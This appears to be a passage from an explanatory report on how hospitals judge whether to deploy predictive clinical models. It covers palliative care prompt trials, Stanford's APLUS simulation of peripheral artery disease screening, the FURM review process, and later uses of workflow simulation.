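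The criticism applies only partly to the Stanford plan. Morrison and colleagues mainly objected to conversations held long before any decision is needed, often with people who are still well. Hospital patients with a high risk of dying within a year are closer to those decisions. According to the Catholic Health Association's *Plea to rethink advance care planning draws praise and criticism*, Meier prefers ongoing conversations with clinicians whom patients know and trust. A flag that prompts one talk with a busy hospital doctor would not provide that.

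### Trials of prompted consultations

The best evidence from patients comes from trials of computer prompts for palliative care. In the largest test of automatic orders, Katherine Courtright and colleagues had 11 US hospitals order a palliative care consultation by default for patients aged 65 or over with advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure. The trial selected patients by age and diagnosis, not with a predictive model, and the hospitals did not have to hire more palliative care staff. Among 24,065 patients, 44% of those with the default order received a consultation, compared with 17% of those under usual care.

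HealthDay's *'Default' Orders for Palliative Care Speed Relief for Hospital Patients in Pain* reports that doctors canceled fewer than 10% of the default orders, yet more than half of the patients never saw the palliative care team, perhaps because it was short of staff. Jung and colleagues simulated roughly this kind of loss, though the loss in their combined scenario was smaller.

The default order did not shorten hospital stays overall, which was the trial's main measure. More patients went on to hospice care, and deaths in the hospital did not change significantly. Healthcare Innovation's *Study Describes Benefits of Ordering Palliative Care in EHR by Default* describes a secondary analysis in which stays were an estimated 9.6% shorter for patients who had a consultation only because of the default. This is compatible with the overall result, because a real benefit to a small share of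 patients may barely change the average. If an extra 27 in every 100 patients had a consultation and their stays fell by 9.6%, the average stay would fall by about 2.6%, too little for the trial to distinguish from no effect.

Other trials show a similar pattern. In *Nudging clinicians to promote serious illness communication for critically ill patients* (2025), Courtright, Singh and colleagues prompted intensive care doctors to record a prognosis, or whether they had offered comfort care. Stays were no shorter, but more patients went to hospice when the prompt asked about comfort care. In a trial closer to Stanford's plan, hospital teams received an emailed one-page guide to discussing goals of care with about 2,500 older patients. NEJM Journal Watch called the effect modest.

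In *Automated EHR alerts strengthen palliative care access*, Hou, Hu and colleagues (2026) reviewed seven randomized trials of automated prompts, which included 125,666 patients. Patients were 2.67 times as likely to have a consultation when an algorithm prompted one, but they found no significant effect on readmissions, intensive care admissions or length of stay. The trials that measured whether care matched the patient's goals included only 262 patients or relatives, too few to settle the outcome that matters most for ACP. None of this directly tests the $8,472 saving, which covers all spending for six months after discharge. But if prompted consultations saved that much, they would probably also reduce readmissions.

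A trial now under way, COMPASS-PC, is much closer to the Stanford design. It will enroll about 78,000 patients at 48 hospitals and compare usual care with palliative care from either specialists or trained general staff, according to the PAIR Center's *Comparing Optimized Models of Primary And Specialist Services for Palliative Care (COMPASS-PC)*. A model selects patients whose predicted risk of dying within a year is at least 70%. The main outcome is the number of days patients spend alive and out of the hospital over six months. If general staff do as well as specialists, hospitals could reach more patients without hiring more specialists. The trial began in February 2026, and Syfrah, a trial directory, lists November 2029 as the expected completion date for the main measurements.

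## Can simulating a workflow guide the decision to deploy a model?

A simulation can show a hospital where flagged patients will get stuck and how many staff are worth assigning to them. Simulation has helped with those questions at Stanford, but the published reasons for adopting or rejecting models have more to do with money and the number of patients affected.

The simulation of advance care planning (ACP) was too coarse to follow patients through a queue. In *APLUS*, Wornow, Ross and colleagues (2023), including Shah, described software that can. In the APLUS ML documentation, the question for a proposed workflow is "will the benefits outweigh the costs, and by how much?"

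### How APLUS works

An analyst describes the workflow as a series of states, such as "doctor reads alert" or "specialist assessment." The software then moves each simulated patient from state to state, one time step after another. Either a rule or chance determines where the patient goes next.

The worked example in APLUS ML's *Tutorial (PAD)* is a workflow for finding peripheral artery disease (PAD), a narrowing of the limb arteries that often goes undiagnosed. Each time step is a day. If a patient's predicted risk is at least 50%, the doctor gets an alert. The doctor has an 80% chance of reading it and then a 95% chance of ordering an ankle-brachial index (ABI) test, which compares blood pressure at the ankle and the arm. If the result is low enough that the patient needs a specialist, the referral has an 80% chance of going through. So a flagged patient who needs a specialist has only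 a 61% chance (0.8 × 0.95 × 0.8) of joining the queue to see one.

In the tutorial, the specialist works only on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays and has two appointments a day, or six a week. Every patient seen uses one appointment, whether or not the patient has PAD, and unused appointments do not carry over. A patient who finds no free appointment tries again the next day, and after 30 days gives up and goes untreated. The analyst can have the software fill appointments at random or in order of predicted risk.

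When a patient reaches the end of the workflow, the software records a utility. In the PAD example, this is a multiplier on the patient's remaining years of life:

| What the patient receives | Healthy patient | Patient with moderate PAD | Patient with severe PAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.6 |
| Medication | 0.95 | 0.9 | – |
| Surgery | 0.7 | – | 0.68 |

For someone with moderate PAD and ten years to live, medication is worth half a year in full health (10 × 0.9 − 10 × 0.85). The values come from clinicians and an earlier cost-effectiveness study of PAD screening.

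### What the utilities imply

With these utilities, wrongly flagging a patient does almost no harm. A healthy patient who has an ABI test usually goes home untreated, and the table assigns no loss to the test itself. Under the tutorial's assumptions about test results, about 4% of healthy patients would get medication they don't need, an average loss of about 0.002 per healthy patient tested. Patients with PAD would gain about 0.09 on average if every step went to plan. The break-even risk is therefore 0.002 / (0.09 + 0.002), or about 2%. With unlimited staff, a clinic could test nearly everyone at appreciable risk and would have little need for a model, so the model is useful in this simulation mainly because appointments are scarce.

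More than half of that average gain comes from about a sixth of the patients with PAD. These patients have an ABI between 0.45 and 0.55 and, according to the tutorial, will eventually need surgery unless treated promptly. Medication is assumed to raise their utility from 0.6 to 0.9, while milder cases gain only 0.05 and patients who have surgery gain 0.08. If medication helped this group no more than it helps the milder cases, the average gain would fall from about 0.09 to 0.05.

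### Nurses with a list, doctors with alerts

The simulated patients came from 4,452 people whose PAD status was known. Each person had a risk score from each of three models that Ghanzouri, Amal and colleagues (2022) developed from health records in *Performance and usability testing of an automated tool*. The AUROCs were 0.96 for a deep learning model (a neural network), 0.91 for a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) and 0.81 for a logistic regression.

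The simulation ran for 500 days with an average of 35 visits a day, or about 17,500 visits in total, so each of the 4,452 people appeared about four times on average. Running it longer would reduce random variation but would not add new patients.

Interviews with clinicians produced two possible workflows. In the first, a central team of nurses reviews the predictions for everyone visiting that day and picks some patients to follow up. The nurses can choose the patients at highest risk or pick at random from those above a threshold. In the second, an alert appears in the patient's record during the visit, and each doctor decides what to do without knowing about other doctors' patients.

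*Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) reported the results as a share of the best case, where treating nobody counts as 0%. When the specialist could see two patients a day, the benefit stopped rising once the nurses could follow up three or four, because extra nurses would only have sent more people to a specialist who was already fully booked.

How the nurses chose patients affected how much the choice of model mattered. When they chose at random from those above a risk threshold, the deep learning model did best, but its advantage became negligible once they could follow up more than three patients a day. When they started with the highest-risk patients, the three models produced similar benefits at every level of nurse capacity. One likely explanation is that even the weakest model can find two or three probable cases among 35 visitors.

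In the UCLA simulation of readmissions, by contrast, the choice of model mattered a great deal even though the clinician saw the riskiest patients first. A hospital can't assume from the PAD result that ranking patients by risk will make up for a weaker model in other settings.

In the doctors' workflow, the main problem was unread alerts. With two specialist appointments a day, doctors had to read more than about 40% of alerts for the deep learning model to do better than sending an alert for every patient. Callahan and colleagues explained that when doctors read more alerts, they refer more people than the specialist can see, so which patients the model flags matters more.

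The 40% figure may be hard to reach. The APLUS ML tutorial cites studies in which doctors overrode up to 96% of alerts, although a doctor can read an alert and still override it. The simulation suggests that if doctors acted on only 4% of PAD alerts, Stanford's best model would do no better than sending an alert for every patient.

Callahan and colleagues raised the specialist's capacity to five patients a day so that they could compare the two workflows directly. The nurses' list was better when doctors ignored many alerts, even if the nurses had little time. Alerts were better when doctors read nearly all of them and the nurses could follow up only a few patients. The comparison somewhat favors the nurses because the simulated nurses never overlook a prediction, though Callahan and colleagues acknowledged that real nurses might. The utilities also leave out what the nurses would cost, because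 they measure only health.

### From a simulation to a decision

Stanford Health Care now makes such a simulation part of a wider review called a FURM assessment (for "fair, useful and reliable AI models"). Every AI system proposed for use there has to go through one. The assessment has three stages:

- **What and why.** The data science team defines the problem and draws the workflow, estimates the benefit with APLUS, projects the finances and interviews people about ethical concerns.
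- **How.** The team works out how to train or install the model, connect it to the hospital's systems and assign responsibility for it.
- **Impact.** The team plans a "silent" period in which the model runs but nobody acts on it, then a live evaluation and continued monitoring.

A committee of hospital and medical school leaders reviews the reports every month. By the time of the 2024 paper, the team had completed the first stage for six uses of AI, and the committee had advanced two of them:

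| Proposed use | Patients affected a year | Financial projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for PAD | About 1,400 | Sustainable | Advanced |
| Estimating calcium in the heart's arteries from CT scans | About 5,800 | Sustainable | Not among the two advanced |
| Preventing emergency visits by cancer patients | About 700 | Needs outside support | Not advanced: nurses too costly for so few patients |
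| Screening for a severe type of heart attack in the emergency department | About 150 | Needs outside support | Not advanced: too few patients |
| Improving documentation and billing codes | About 35,000 | Sustainable | Advanced |
| Identifying sepsis acquired in the hospital | About 2,700 | Needs outside support | Not advanced: missed cases too costly relative to the benefit |

The stated reasons for these decisions don't include any results from APLUS. Callahan and colleagues described a "worthy project" as one that should benefit many patients, looks financially sustainable and has ethical problems that the hospital can monitor or fix. Simulation may have informed the committee's view of the benefit to patients, but Callahan and colleagues published detailed simulation results only for PAD. They also did not need a usefulness simulation for every proposal. For a tool that drafts replies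 to patients' messages, they assessed only the ethics before a pilot.

For PAD, the simulation was more useful for planning staffing levels. The assessment recommended going ahead, provided that Stanford worked out how many technicians and specialists it needed. The next step was to find clinicians with time to do the work. If all 1,400 patients a year needed a specialist, a clinic with two appointments every weekday (about 520 a year) could see just over a third of them.

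The financial projection treats false positives differently from net benefit. Much of the expected margin came from ABI tests on false positives, which Callahan and colleagues warned might draw scrutiny from insurers. A false positive is at best neutral for the patient but can bring the hospital money, so a "financially sustainable" model doesn't necessarily do more good than harm.

The ethics review raised another concern. One aim was to miss fewer cases of PAD among patients who are not white men, but early data suggested that most of the patients screened would be white. The reviewers did not know whether enough other patients would be screened to detect benefits or harms among them.

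### The PAD workflow in use

Stanford's PAD workflow, which went live on May 15, 2025, differs slightly from both simulated versions (Tsering, 2025, *Stanford develops AI tool to identify peripheral artery disease*). The model identifies patients who may have undiagnosed PAD. Stanford then asks them about symptoms, through its patient portal or as staff show them to the exam room. The primary care doctor gets a notification only if the patient has symptoms, and can then refer the patient to the vascular clinic for an ABI test and follow-up.

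The symptom check should spare doctors many alerts, which may make them more willing to act on the rest. But about half of people with PAD have no symptoms, so the check could remove about half of the true positives that the simulation counted. Some patients with symptoms will also not answer. If 100 flagged patients have PAD, 50 of them have symptoms, and 70% of those 50 answer, doctors will hear about only 35.

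That may still be a sensible trade. Sneha Jain, a Stanford cardiologist, told Tsering that the aim was to find patients with "undiagnosed, symptomatic PAD." The planning documents published by Callahan and colleagues also noted that there was little evidence for antiplatelet drugs (which reduce clotting) in people without symptoms. If treatment does little for those people, the hospital loses less by missing them than the simulation implies. Either way, Stanford can't assume that the live workflow will have the same expected benefit as the simulated one. To estimate the live workflow's benefit, it would need to add the symptom check to the simulation as a new state and estimate how many patients answer.

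The plans also specified a random forest, although the deep learning model had done best in the simulation. Callahan and colleagues did not explain the choice. It should make little difference if staff work from a ranked list, because the three models performed about equally well under that workflow.

Tsering's article appeared three weeks after the launch, too early to report patient outcomes. Stanford planned to monitor the system, the model's performance and the effect on operations. Monitoring can show how many flagged patients get an ABI test, but the hospital needs a comparison group to find out how many would have been diagnosed anyway.

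The earlier FURM plan included a controlled comparison. Staff would sort eligible patients by risk, assign them alternately to outreach or a control group, and compare PAD diagnoses over 12 months. Secondary measures included statin prescriptions, quality of life and deaths, with heart attacks and amputations left for longer follow-up. Callahan and colleagues called this randomization, but alternation is weaker than random assignment because staff can tell which group the next patient will join. The number of patients was still undecided.

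Elsie Ross, a vascular surgeon and co-author of the PAD models and of APLUS, leads a trial of an AI screening tool for undiagnosed PAD. UC San Diego lists the trial's main outcome as the rate of new PAD diagnoses among people aged 50 to 85, with new preventive treatments as a secondary outcome. A program that leads to more tests will probably find more PAD, so the treatment figures should be a better indication of whether patients benefit, though they don't show whether patients have fewer heart attacks or amputations.

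### Advance care planning in use

Stanford has also used an ACP workflow with hospital patients. Ron Li and colleagues described it in a 2022 NEJM Catalyst article on two AI-guided workflows for clinical teams. They did not randomly assign patients to the workflow, so they can't isolate the model's effect. Staff training and closer attention to ACP conversations could also lead doctors to record more of them. Some of the conversations would have happened anyway, as the Quebec study of code status orders showed.

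### New uses and remaining limits

A team outside Stanford now plans to use APLUS for hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, which takes much longer to diagnose. This hereditary connective tissue disorder causes loose joints and chronic pain. No laboratory or genetic test can confirm it, and patients wait an average of 22.1 years for a diagnosis, according to Arvan, Feinstein and colleagues (2026), in *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*. The team will train a model on records from three health systems to flag patients for evaluation. They will then simulate how much sooner patients would be diagnosed when specialists are scarce, and look for the best threshold.

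Capacity could easily be the main obstacle here. A study in Wales found that about 1 in 500 people had been diagnosed with the syndrome. Suppose a model screens 10,000 people, 20 of whom have the syndrome, and it catches 80% of cases and correctly clears 95% of everyone else. It would flag 16 true positives and 499 false positives. A clinic with ten new appointments a week would need about a year to see all 515 people, and only one in 32 would have the syndrome. The true prevalence is uncertain, and if it is higher, a larger share of the people flagged would have the syndrome.

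When Arvan and colleagues published the protocol in August 2026, they had no results and had received records from one of the three sites. They expect to have an estimate of the reduction in diagnostic delay by mid-2027. That estimate will come from a simulation, so a later study would still have to check whether patients actually get a diagnosis sooner.

With APLUS, an analyst has to decide in advance which facts about a patient matter and write them into the workflow. In *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid some of this work by training a neural network on records from a Boston hospital to generate the course of a patient's illness. They then had the simulated patients compete for beds and staff. The same network can help answer several questions, such as how many beds to open or which tasks nurses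 should do first.

Their results show how a bottleneck can move, as it did from the nurses to the specialist in the PAD simulation. When they increased an understaffed unit from 16 beds to 64, the wait for a bed disappeared, but the average wait for routine care rose from about 1.4 hours to between 3.6 and 4.6 hours because the same staff had more patients to look after.

The length of a simulated delay can depend heavily on how the analyst models patients. With 12 beds, the average wait for admission was about 44 hours using the neural network and 25 hours using a simpler statistical model. With both models, adding beds cut the wait to almost nothing, but a hospital deciding whether 14 beds would be enough might get different answers depending on the model.

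The records did not show how long patients had queued or how many staff were on duty, so Li and colleagues took arrival rates, task times and capacities from published ranges and their own scenarios. They also did not estimate how delayed care affects survival. The network learned how patients fared under the care they received, which is not enough to determine how the same patients would have fared if they had waited longer. The PAD simulation also omits the effect of delay, giving a patient who sees the specialist after four weeks the same utility as one who goes on the first day.
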